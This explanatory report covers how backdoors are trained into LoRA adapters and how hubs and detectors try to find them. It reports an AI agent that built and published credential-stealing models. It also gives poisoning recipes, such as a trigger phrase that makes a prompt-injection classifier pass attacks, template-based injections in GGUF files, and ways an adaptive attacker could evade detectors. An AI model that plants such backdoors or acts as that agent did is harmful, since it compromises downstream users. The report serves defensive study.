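# Vetting machine-learning adapters at hub scale: how automated checks for backdoors work and how far they can be trusted

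## What is an adapter, and what would vetting one mean?

An adapter is a small file of trained numbers that changes how a large pretrained AI model, called the base model, behaves. It works only when attached to the base model it was trained for. People share adapters on hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no way to check what data it was trained on. Vetting an adapter means deciding, before anyone relies on it, whether it is safe to attach. This is difficult because an adapter can carry a backdoor, a behaviour deliberately trained into it that appears only in response to a certain input, and nobody can find that behaviour by reading the numbers the way a programmer reads code.

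### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers arranged in tables called matrices. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of these matrices. The model learns its weights during pre-training, when it picks up general patterns from a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task, such as summarising documents or sorting emails.

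Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. A hundred fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes, at 350 gigabytes each. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a compact description of the change. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, for one copy of the base model and a hundred adapters of 35 megabytes each. LoRA has since become the most common kind of adapter.

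Take one weight matrix of the base model and call it W₀. Fine-tuning amounts to adding a change, the update ΔW, so that the layer uses W₀ + ΔW. LoRA requires the update to be the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

A constant scaling factor also multiplies the product. Suppose W₀ turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of 4,096. With a rank of 16, the matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 again. The layer adds this result to W₀'s output. Since B starts as all zeros, the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins, and every later difference between them comes from the adapter's training.

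A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of entries in a LoRA pair as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. An adapter holds one such pair for every matrix its maker chose to adapt.

The adapter holds only 0.8% as many numbers as W₀, but it can alter every entry of W₀, because multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 table. The rank limits how complex the change can be, since everything the update does to that layer has to pass through 16 numbers. This restriction is mild for many tasks. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide.

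Users can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another while the base model stays in memory, or they can merge it by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the sum. A merged model runs no slower than the original, but it is harder to inspect because recovering the update requires finding the right base model and subtracting its weights.

### How a backdoor gets into an adapter

The input that activates a backdoor is its trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic or some other condition. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. A useful trigger has to be rare. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes rarity in its definition of a trojan, a term it uses roughly interchangeably with "backdoor", because a trigger that turned up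 in normal use would hurt the model's performance and make its users suspicious.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) presents a more realistic case, using a rank-16 adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights. The adapted model was meant to protect other AI systems from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a system is processing. It had to label each prompt with one word, "injection" or "benign". A developer might well download such a classifier to screen an application's input.

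Lelle added a few poisoned examples to 546 clean training examples. A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Lelle made each one by taking a real injection prompt, putting the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation of an internet standard) in front of it, and switching its label to benign. Training then went ahead as usual.

Two measurements matter afterwards. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test prompts that the adapter labels correctly. Lelle measured it on 116 prompts. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure this, Lelle put the trigger in front of the 60 test prompts that were injections and counted how many the adapter let through.

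| Poisoned examples added | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 1 |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% | 3 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 95.1% | 3 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% | 3 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 96.8% | 3 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 95.7% | 3 |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% | 1 |

With ten poisoned examples, the attack had no effect. The 1.7% is one prompt out of 60, the same as for the clean adapter. With 25, a little over 4% of the training data, all 60 triggered injections got through. Between 15 and 25, the attack's success rate rises steeply but unevenly. At 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation across the three runs was about 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this spread to which prompts were poisoned. That is plausible, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training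 data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

The success rate depends on the set-up. In single runs on a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, five poisoned examples gave 58% success and 15 gave a fully reliable backdoor. On the smaller model, 25 poisoned examples gave 53% success at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, so halving the rank from 16 weakened the backdoor without preventing it. A longer trigger made of common English words averaged 79% success.

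The trigger a model learns may also differ from the one the attacker trained. In the fully backdoored Qwen 1.5B adapters, almost any citation of an RFC (the numbered documents that define internet standards) activated the backdoor, while similar-looking citations of other standards mostly did not. A small Llama model from Meta, trained on the same data, responded to the opening word "per" instead. Microsoft, in a post on its own backdoor scanner, reports that fragments of a trigger, in some models a single token, can also set off the behaviour in other language models. A defender could therefore find the backdoor with more than one string, though how many depends on the trigger and the base model. Lelle could not explain why the two models responded to different words.

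These results come from a single preprint on a narrow task with one-word answers, so the figure of 25 may not hold for an adapter that writes code or holds conversations. The result that matters for vetting is that clean accuracy barely changes from the top row of the table to the bottom.

### Four things that vetting could mean

When a hub says it has "scanned" an adapter, it might have checked any of four things, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

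Vetting can check whether the files carry malicious code. A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft treats tampering with the code as a familiar security problem. An attacker can plant malware in a model's files so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. File scanners look for this malware but don't examine what the weights have learned, so they can miss a backdoor like the one in Lelle's classifier, which needs no malicious code.

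Vetting an adapter can mean checking whether its weights hide a backdoor. A backdoored adapter file contains the usual matrices in the usual format, with no hostile program to find. The only thing wrong with the matrices is what they make the model do when the input contains the trigger.

Vetting can check whether an adapter is openly harmful. Someone can fine-tune a model to remove its safety training, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. The behaviour is always visible, so it is comparatively easy to test for. A tester can attach the adapter, send the model a set of requests that the base model refuses, and read the answers. The publisher may advertise the missing refusals, in which case the hub has to decide whether to host the adapter.

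Vetting could mean checking whether an adapter does what its description claims. A supposed medical summariser might summarise badly, or might be a copy of something else. Ordinary testing on the claimed task shows whether it does what it should. Lelle's adapter would pass, because it classifies prompts well when they lack the trigger.

The questions can overlap, since an attacker could train a trigger that switches off the model's refusals. Hidden backdoors are the main subject here because attackers design them to evade the usual tests.

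### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

According to NIST, monitoring standard measures such as accuracy usually reveals poisoning attacks that degrade a model on all its inputs. A backdoor is harder to detect this way because the model behaves normally on nearly all inputs. Lelle's clean adapter and the one trained with 25 poisoned examples each labelled 111 of the 116 test prompts correctly. Even the adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples showed no meaningful difference from a clean one in a standard accuracy report.

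A larger test set does not help much if none of its prompts contains the trigger, and it is unlikely to include the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. Inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, which improves the odds, in some cases enormously, but a tester cannot count on this when the attacker chose the phrase.

Even if a test prompt contains the trigger, a person or program must also recognise the output as wrong. That is simple for a classifier whose test prompts come with correct labels, but much harder if the backdoor makes a coding assistant write slightly insecure code, which can look like an ordinary mistake. Microsoft concludes that a practical detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

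### What the defender has to work with

The defender is whoever must judge the adapter before use, whether a hub or a single user. In Lelle's account, the defender has the adapter's weights, the base model and a description of the adapter's intended task, and can feed the combined model any input. The defender may also have a trusted clean adapter for the same task, but can't count on having one. The defender does not have the training data, the trigger or the attacker's intended output, and cannot rely on the uploader's identity or history beyond what the hub displays.

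Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give the defender even less, only the adapter's weights, reasoning that a hub may have to screen large numbers of adapters before running any of them. The two positions lead to two kinds of detector. A weight-level detector examines only the adapter's weights, while a behavioural detector attaches the adapter to the base model and examines the outputs.

The attacker seems to be in a much easier position. In Lelle's set-up, the attacker controls the training data and procedure, writes the public description, and can test the finished adapter on any input before uploading it. The attacker cannot alter the base model, since users can verify their copy by its hash (a digital fingerprint of the file), and does not control the software in which the victim runs it. Nothing in this set-up prevents an attacker from testing the adapter against a published detector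 and retraining it until it passes. Someone who does this is an adaptive attacker, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues mostly assume that they do not face one.

### How to read a detector's scores

Most detectors give each adapter a suspicion score and flag any that score above a cut-off somebody has chosen. For example, if ten adapters are scored from 0 to 100, the five backdoored ones might score 90, 80, 70, 50 and 30, and the five clean ones 60, 40, 20, 15 and 10.

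Recall is the share of backdoored adapters that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean adapters that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 45 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

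Lowering the cut-off catches more backdoors but also flags more clean adapters. No cut-off avoids both kinds of error with these scores, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

Researchers often summarise a check's performance across all possible cut-offs in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The backdoored adapters at 90, 80 and 70 each score above all five clean ones, the one at 50 scores above four, and the one at 30 scores above three. The backdoored adapter therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

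An AUC of 1.0 means only that the detector ranked every backdoored adapter in the test above every clean one. It does not provide a cut-off that will work on other adapters, and the test can include very few adapters. Lelle calibrated the main detectors against four clean adapters and acknowledges this limitation in the preprint. A detector that wrongly flags one clean adapter in five would still pass all four about 41% of the time.

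## How many adapters are public, and what do hubs check now?

How much a detector's mistakes matter depends partly on how many adapters it has to check. Published figures support a count of hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face, and perhaps a million when the hubs for image models are included, but not the "millions of adapters" that people loosely mention. Hugging Face already scans uploads, but only for malicious files.

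### Counting adapters

Lelle wrote in May 2026 that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), a study of combining adapters that strangers uploaded, gives the same order of magnitude for Hugging Face alone. It cites the hub's filter for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA.

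Millions of models of all kinds are public, but most are not adapters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and a security scan in November 2026 covered 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that each hold one model's or adapter's files).

The adapter count could be too high or too low because the filter depends on labels attached to each repository. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical label missing or wrong. The count leaves out adapters without the right label and adapters that their makers merged into the base model before uploading.

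The filter also counts adapters that are of little use to anyone. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 adapters from search results for two families of base model and tested whether each would work on the specific base model chosen for the study. Six passed, but 66% of the adapters that loaded had been trained for a different base model, such as a neighbouring version, and may work well on that. A further 18% had weights close to zero and had probably learned almost nothing.

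Adapters are harder to count on Civitai, the best-known hub for image models. API Evangelist's *Civitai*, a third-party profile of the site, gives a total of over a million files, but that includes full models and two other kinds of component as well as LoRA adapters. Runpod, a vendor that supplies Civitai with computing power, advertises more than 868,000 LoRAs trained each month, but users may publish only a few of them. Adding the hubs' totals together would also count some files twice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them.

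A million is therefore a reasonable round number to plan for across all hubs, though nobody's count establishes it.

### New uploads and the spread over base models

Based on the two totals for Hugging Face, the hub gained about 1.4 million model repositories between the 2025 study and the November 2026 scan, or at most about 3,000 a day after deletions. If Hugging Face holds between 200,000 and 900,000 adapters, they make up between 6% and 27% of its repositories. If new uploads have the same mix, between 200 and 800 adapters arrive on an average day. This is a crude estimate, but it suggests that keeping up with new adapters is a much smaller job than checking the existing ones.

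Adapters are spread unevenly across base models. Laufer and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct derivatives of any model on the hub. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* names Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, as the base with the most public LoRAs. The two claims are hard to compare because the first covers every type of derivative, including fully fine-tuned models and compressed copies, and the second may cover only language models.

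Many less popular models also have derivatives. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 in Laufer and colleagues' data, spanning five generations as people fine-tuned models that others had already fine-tuned. An adapter's base model may therefore be a little-known derivative, and anyone who wants to run the adapter has to find that exact version first.

Even adapters for a single base model differ a good deal. The LoRA-recycling study started from the public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and dropped those that had no licence, were not stored in the safetensors format, were trained for other kinds of task or used unusual LoRA features. It also removed some whose matrices did not fit the stated base model or contained extremely large or invalid numbers. The remaining 958 varied in rank and in which parts of the model they changed. A detector for a whole hub would have to handle both this variety and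 the broken files.

### What Hugging Face runs on an upload

heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on two malicious models, describes the results of three checks that the hub displayed for one file. ClamAV is an antivirus program, which mainly compares files with known malware. Picklescan looks for dangerous instructions in files saved in a format called pickle. The third check comes from Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face.

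Pickle has its own scanner because opening a pickle file can run a program. Python, the language of most machine-learning software, uses pickle to save and load objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call other functions on the computer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that an attacker can use this to run their own code when a victim loads the model. File scanners have missed malicious pickle files, including the two models in both news reports.

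Attackers have disguised malicious pickle files as adapters. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository called "test-lora-weights" whose two supposed weight files were pickles. Loading them ran commands, collected information from the machine and connected to outside servers. When Ali reported the repository on 5 May 2026, the hub's scan had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

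The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI had examined more than four million models on the hub and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (1.3%), an average of nearly seven per affected model. Some of these models may not contain malware, because "suspicious" can cover a file that merely uses a risky function. The hub had fewer than four million public repositories six months later, so Protect AI's total probably includes deleted models or counts some more than once.

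### Why a safe file can hold a backdoored adapter

The safetensors format was designed to avoid the problem with pickle. A safetensors file starts with a list of the matrices it holds, giving the name, dimensions, number format and position of each. The rest of the file is the numbers in those matrices, which the loading program copies into memory. The file contains no instructions for the program to carry out, so an attacker cannot use it to run code.

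This protection does not cover how the stored numbers affect a model's behavior. Lelle's backdoored classifier could be stored in a valid safetensors file.

The hub's labels can hide this distinction from users. On the page for *peft-model-repo*, an ordinary adapter uploaded by the user huchiahsi, Hugging Face put the word "Safe" next to every file, including a five-kilobyte text description and 332 megabytes of trained weights. The label covers most of what a user would worry about in the text file. When applied to the weights, it means that the scanners found no malicious code, but a user could easily take it to mean more.

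Using safetensors for the weights does not make the whole repository harmless either, because its other files may contain code or settings that affect the model. The next two cases, both from November 2026, used such files.

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malware hidden in the GGUF file format and found five malicious repositories. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published through the security project Malspark, reports the results.

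GGUF is a popular file format for running language models on a personal computer. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that these files can include instructions for the model as well as weights. One part of the file is the chat template, a small program that arranges the user's message and any other instructions into the text the model reads. Whoever controls the template can add text to a conversation without the user seeing it.

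The five repositories belonged to two accounts. The first, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program added after the weights in each file. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything after the weights, so the trojan did nothing by itself. Mir2k later changed the chat templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack the trojan.

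The second account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen model with no trojan inside. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that when a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the copies' templates inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. This is dangerous mainly when the model runs as an agent, a program that can carry out commands on a computer by itself.

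The timdedid models behave much like backdoored ones, because a phrase in the input sets off hidden behaviour. But unlike in a trained backdoor, the attacker wrote the trigger into the template as ordinary program text, so an inspector can read it there and remove it by replacing the template.

#### How one person could scan the whole hub

Of the 3.27 million repositories, 226,310 had GGUF files. Faisal puts their total size at 2.56 petabytes, or about 11 gigabytes per repository. Downloading all of that at one gigabit per second would take about 237 days, but the scan is dated to a single day.

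A scanner can look for extra data at the end of a GGUF file without reading the weights. The file begins with a header that holds the chat template and a table showing where each block of weights is stored. From this header, the scanner can work out where the last block should end and compare that with the file's size. If the file is longer than it should be, the scanner can fetch and inspect the extra bytes. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木*, for the Hong Kong news site HK01, that Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, inspects the start and end of a remote file in this way without downloading the rest. Reading ten megabytes from each GGUF repository would total about 2.3 terabytes, which the same connection could fetch in around five hours.

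The shortcut works because an attacker can hide a program or a template in only a few places. A learned backdoor can be anywhere in the weights, which this kind of scan skips. Adapters are far smaller than full models, so reading all of their weights is more realistic.

#### A file that changed after upload

Mir2k's models had been public for several days before their templates became malicious. On 26 November the account rewrote both templates twice, about nine hours apart. A template check on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, but a check for extra bytes at the end of the files would have found the trojan.

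An adapter's publisher can do the same thing by uploading a harmless version, waiting for it to pass the checks and gather users, and then replacing the weights. A hub would have to examine every new version, and users would have to confirm that the version they load is one that has been examined. Signing ties a file to a publisher and can show that the file has not changed since it was signed, but a malicious publisher can sign the replacement too.

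#### What five in three million means

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, which supports the finding that they were malicious. The scan looked for hidden data and poisoned templates in one file format on one day, so five is not a count of all the malware on the hub, and it gives no indication of how many adapters have backdoors in their weights.

Removing the repositories did not remove every copy of the models. Faisal reports 2,807 downloads before the takedown and says a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

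Download totals are also a poor measure of harm or trust. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so at most 2,428 users could have been affected by then. Attackers may also inflate the numbers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a repository imitating an OpenAI release reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, many of them suspected to be fake. A hub that vetted only popular adapters would let attackers influence which ones it checked.

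### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog found an account that seemed to belong to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent published a fake version of a small Llama model whose files would steal passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it with permission to run the repository's code. It then tested the model on itself. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware had sent the agent's credentials to a public Hugging Face page.

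JFrog concluded with high confidence from those leaked records that the malware was made by ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

The agent then published nine more repositories that tested how other software loads models. Five hours after the first upload, it released a second malicious model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

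This attack also relied on code, and a detector that examined only weights would have had nothing to check in the second model. But the agent could publish, test and revise its uploads within hours. An adaptive attacker needs to do much the same to get a backdoored adapter past a published detector, although training adapters takes more computing power than writing a script.

Attackers can also publish in bulk. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers another JFrog finding from the end of the same month, in which 175 accounts created 3,501 Spaces (pages that host small applications) on Hugging Face in one day. The pages led visitors to malware on other sites. The attackers also made at least 201 model repositories, some empty. A hub that planned its checks around an average day's uploads could fall behind during such a burst.

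### Has anyone found a backdoored adapter on a public hub?

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a backdoor in an adapter's weights. The attackers used pickle files, scripts, chat templates, programs attached to model files and links to other sites. The three scanners that heise online names look for malicious files. There are tools for testing what an adapter has learned, including Microsoft's scanner for language models, but none of the reports on Hugging Face describes the hub running such tests.

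The Next Web writes that JFrog and ReversingLabs found models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face in 2024. In security reports like this, "backdoor" often means code that gives an attacker access to a computer. For example, the two models that Help Net Security covered opened a connection that let someone else control the victim's machine. This had nothing to do with how the models were trained.

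The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare. Researchers find malicious code because they have scanners for it and it leaves traces, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server. A backdoored adapter may leave no such trace. Few attackers may have tried, since stealing passwords with a script is easier and brings results sooner, but we can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

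To confirm a case after a detector raises an alarm, someone would still have to find an input that reliably triggers the behaviour, show that the base model does not behave that way without the adapter, and give some reason to think the publisher intended it. The training data would help with the last step, but it is seldom available. One study cited in *When Models Meet Users* found that only 14% of 159,000 models on Hugging Face disclosed their training datasets.

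## What do the weights reveal without running the model?

Everything an adapter has learned is in its matrices, so a backdoor must leave some mark there, and weight-level detectors look for it. Three of these detectors, published between 2024 and 2026, distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly or almost perfectly in their developers' main tests. But the studies differ on what the mark is, and the test adapters were made with the same recipes as those used to build the detectors.

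### Why a backdoor might stand out

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks an update ΔW into a sum of simple steps. Each step measures how strongly one pattern is present in the layer's input and adds one pattern to the layer's output in proportion. The singular value is the strength of the step:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In the strongest step, v₁ is the input pattern, u₁ is the output pattern and σ₁ is the singular value. The other steps follow from strongest to weakest. A rank-16 update has at most 16 steps in total.

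A backdoor that outputs "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears is a simple rule. One step could implement most of it, with an input pattern that responds to the trigger and an output pattern that pushes the model towards the response. Ordinary tasks such as following instructions presumably need many adjustments of similar strength. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore expect a backdoored adapter to have one unusually large singular value, and a clean adapter to have values closer in size.

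*Watch the Weights* (2025) claims more broadly that the strongest directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base encode the main abilities that fine-tuning added. It uses those directions to monitor and steer the fine-tuned model. The claim makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't settle it, because the main thing an adapter learned might be its ordinary task, and the backdoor might then be in weaker directions.

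### From an adapter to twenty numbers

The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built examines only the 21st layer. It checks the updates to the query, key, value and output projections, four matrices in the layer's attention block, the part that lets the model draw on earlier tokens.

To avoid working with the full-size table that B and A produce, the detector uses QR factorisation, which splits a tall matrix into two parts. One part, Q, only rotates, and the other, R, is small and square. Applying this to B and to A turned on its side gives

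ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The rotations preserve lengths, so the small matrix in the middle has the same singular values as the full update. For a rank-16 update, this matrix is 16 by 16, or 256 numbers.

The detector then computes five statistics for each of the four projections:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the update and equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)
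- the concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), which is the strongest step's share of the total
- the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where each p is one singular value's share of the total
- the kurtosis, K, which is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest

Entropy is low when one step dominates and high when the steps are even. Two small made-up updates, each with four singular values that add up to 10, show how the statistics behave:

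| | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 9.02 |
| Concentration E | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Entropy H | 1.28 | 0.43 |

For the even update, E is 4/10. The four shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

For the concentrated update, E is 9/10 and

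H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.03 ln 0.03 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.43

With four singular values, H can go no higher than ln 4, or 1.39, which it reaches when all four are equal.

Doubling every entry of an update would double σ₁ and the Frobenius norm but leave E, H and K unchanged, so the detector measures both an update's size and its shape. It does not use the patterns u and v, so it can show that one step dominates but not what that step does.

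The detector computes five statistics for each of four projections, giving 20 numbers per adapter. It rescales each number using that number's average and spread in the calibration set, a collection of adapters known to be clean or backdoored. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The developers hold back part of the calibration set to choose the threshold, which falls in the gap between the clean and backdoored scores.

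### Perfect separation on three base models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on three base models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with a separate detector for each. The calibration set for each model had 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and the test set had 50 of each. On all three models, every backdoored test adapter scored above every clean one.

An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, is on the ICLR 2026 website. It covered only Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives, although the detector wrongly flagged one of 50 clean adapters, which is exactly 2%. It also missed two of 50 backdoored ones. This version added the four projections' updates together before computing the five statistics, so the other projections could mask a backdoor that stood out in one. The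 later version sensibly keeps the projections separate, but on Llama it classifies only three more adapters in a hundred correctly.

The earlier paper also works through an example of one backdoored adapter, but the figures are inconsistent. The adapter's largest singular value is 8.5 and its concentration is 0.92, so its singular values must add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum, yet the paper reports it as 12.3. This does not invalidate the test results, but the example can't be relied on as measurements from a real adapter.

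#### Which statistics carried the signal

In the earlier version, kurtosis and concentration together received about 80% of the weight in the final score, and entropy received 4%. Entropy can still be informative on its own, but it measures nearly the same thing as concentration, so a detector that already uses one gains little from the other.

In the later version, some single statistics separated the two groups well, but none was the best on all three base models, so the developers kept all 20. The result fits a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a backdoor changes the size and shape of an update in ways that depend on the base model. It gives little support to the idea of a universal spike in the first singular value.

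More direct support comes from the tokens that the strongest step in Llama's output projection pushed the model towards. The researchers ranked these tokens using the step's output pattern and recorded the rank of the first one belonging to the attacker's word, "HACKED", or 21 if none appeared in the top 20. Clean adapters averaged 21. Backdoored adapters averaged 20.35 when 1% of their training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. The strongest step came to hold the backdoor's response as the poisoning increased, but at 1% it almost never did.

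The backdoor in that test was also relatively easy to detect. "HACKED" is a fixed word with no place in normal answers, so the adapter has to learn a new output. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant choose a slightly less secure function would reuse words the adapter already produces, so its output pattern might be much harder to detect.

#### The choice of layer

The detector reads layer 21 because backdoors were easiest to separate there. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured 0.27 for adapters trained on layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less, with layer 21 scores of 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32.

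These figures are scores, not detection rates. Each combines the size of the weight change with three measures from probes, which are simple classifiers that examine a model's internal activity while it runs. Screening an adapter doesn't require running the model, but the researchers ran models to choose which layer to examine. Many adapters change every layer, and a detector that examines only one can catch a backdoor only if it changes that layer enough.

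### PEFTGuard: letting a neural network find the pattern

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on adapters' weight updates to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. The network learned the differences from the data, so the method does not assume in advance what a backdoor looks like. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

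The researchers first built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering several base models, tasks, attacks and adapter types. They poisoned 5% of the training examples for each backdoored adapter. They included adapters whose backdoors rarely worked, because even an occasional toxic answer could do harm.

PEFTGuard multiplies B by A in every layer, usually for the query and value projections. This gives adapters of different ranks the same shape. It also removes an ambiguity, since doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both matrices but not the update they produce. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the result is 64 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter.

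A convolutional layer, a component common in image recognition, scans and condenses the stack. Further layers use the condensed version to classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. The researchers used 80% of the adapters in each experiment to develop the classifier and kept 20% for testing.

Sun and colleagues tried several kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7B. Some were rare words such as "cf" or fixed sentences such as "no cross, no crown". Others had no fixed wording; one attack rewrote the input with a particular grammatical structure, and another in the style of the Bible. The table shows their results, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy is the share of adapters that PEFTGuard classified correctly.

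| Training data | Trigger | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Fixed sentence | 100% | 1.000 |
| Instructions, simpler attack | Rare word | 100% | 1.000 |
| Instructions, harder attack | Sentences naming a football club | 100% | 1.000 |
| News topics | Fixed sentence | 98.33% | 0.996 |
| News topics | Rare words | 100% | 1.000 |
| News topics | Grammatical structure | 99.33% | 0.998 |
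| News topics | Biblical style | 100% | 1.000 |
| Film reviews | Fixed sentence | 99.33% | 0.997 |
| Film reviews | Rare words | 100% | 1.000 |
| Film reviews | Grammatical structure | 99.00% | 0.984 |
| Film reviews | Biblical style | 99.67% | 1.000 |

PEFTGuard found backdoors triggered by grammar or style about as reliably as the others, even though a tester who tried a list of suspicious words would be unlikely to activate them. But each score comes from testing PEFTGuard on the same kind of attack it was trained on. Its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was often far lower.

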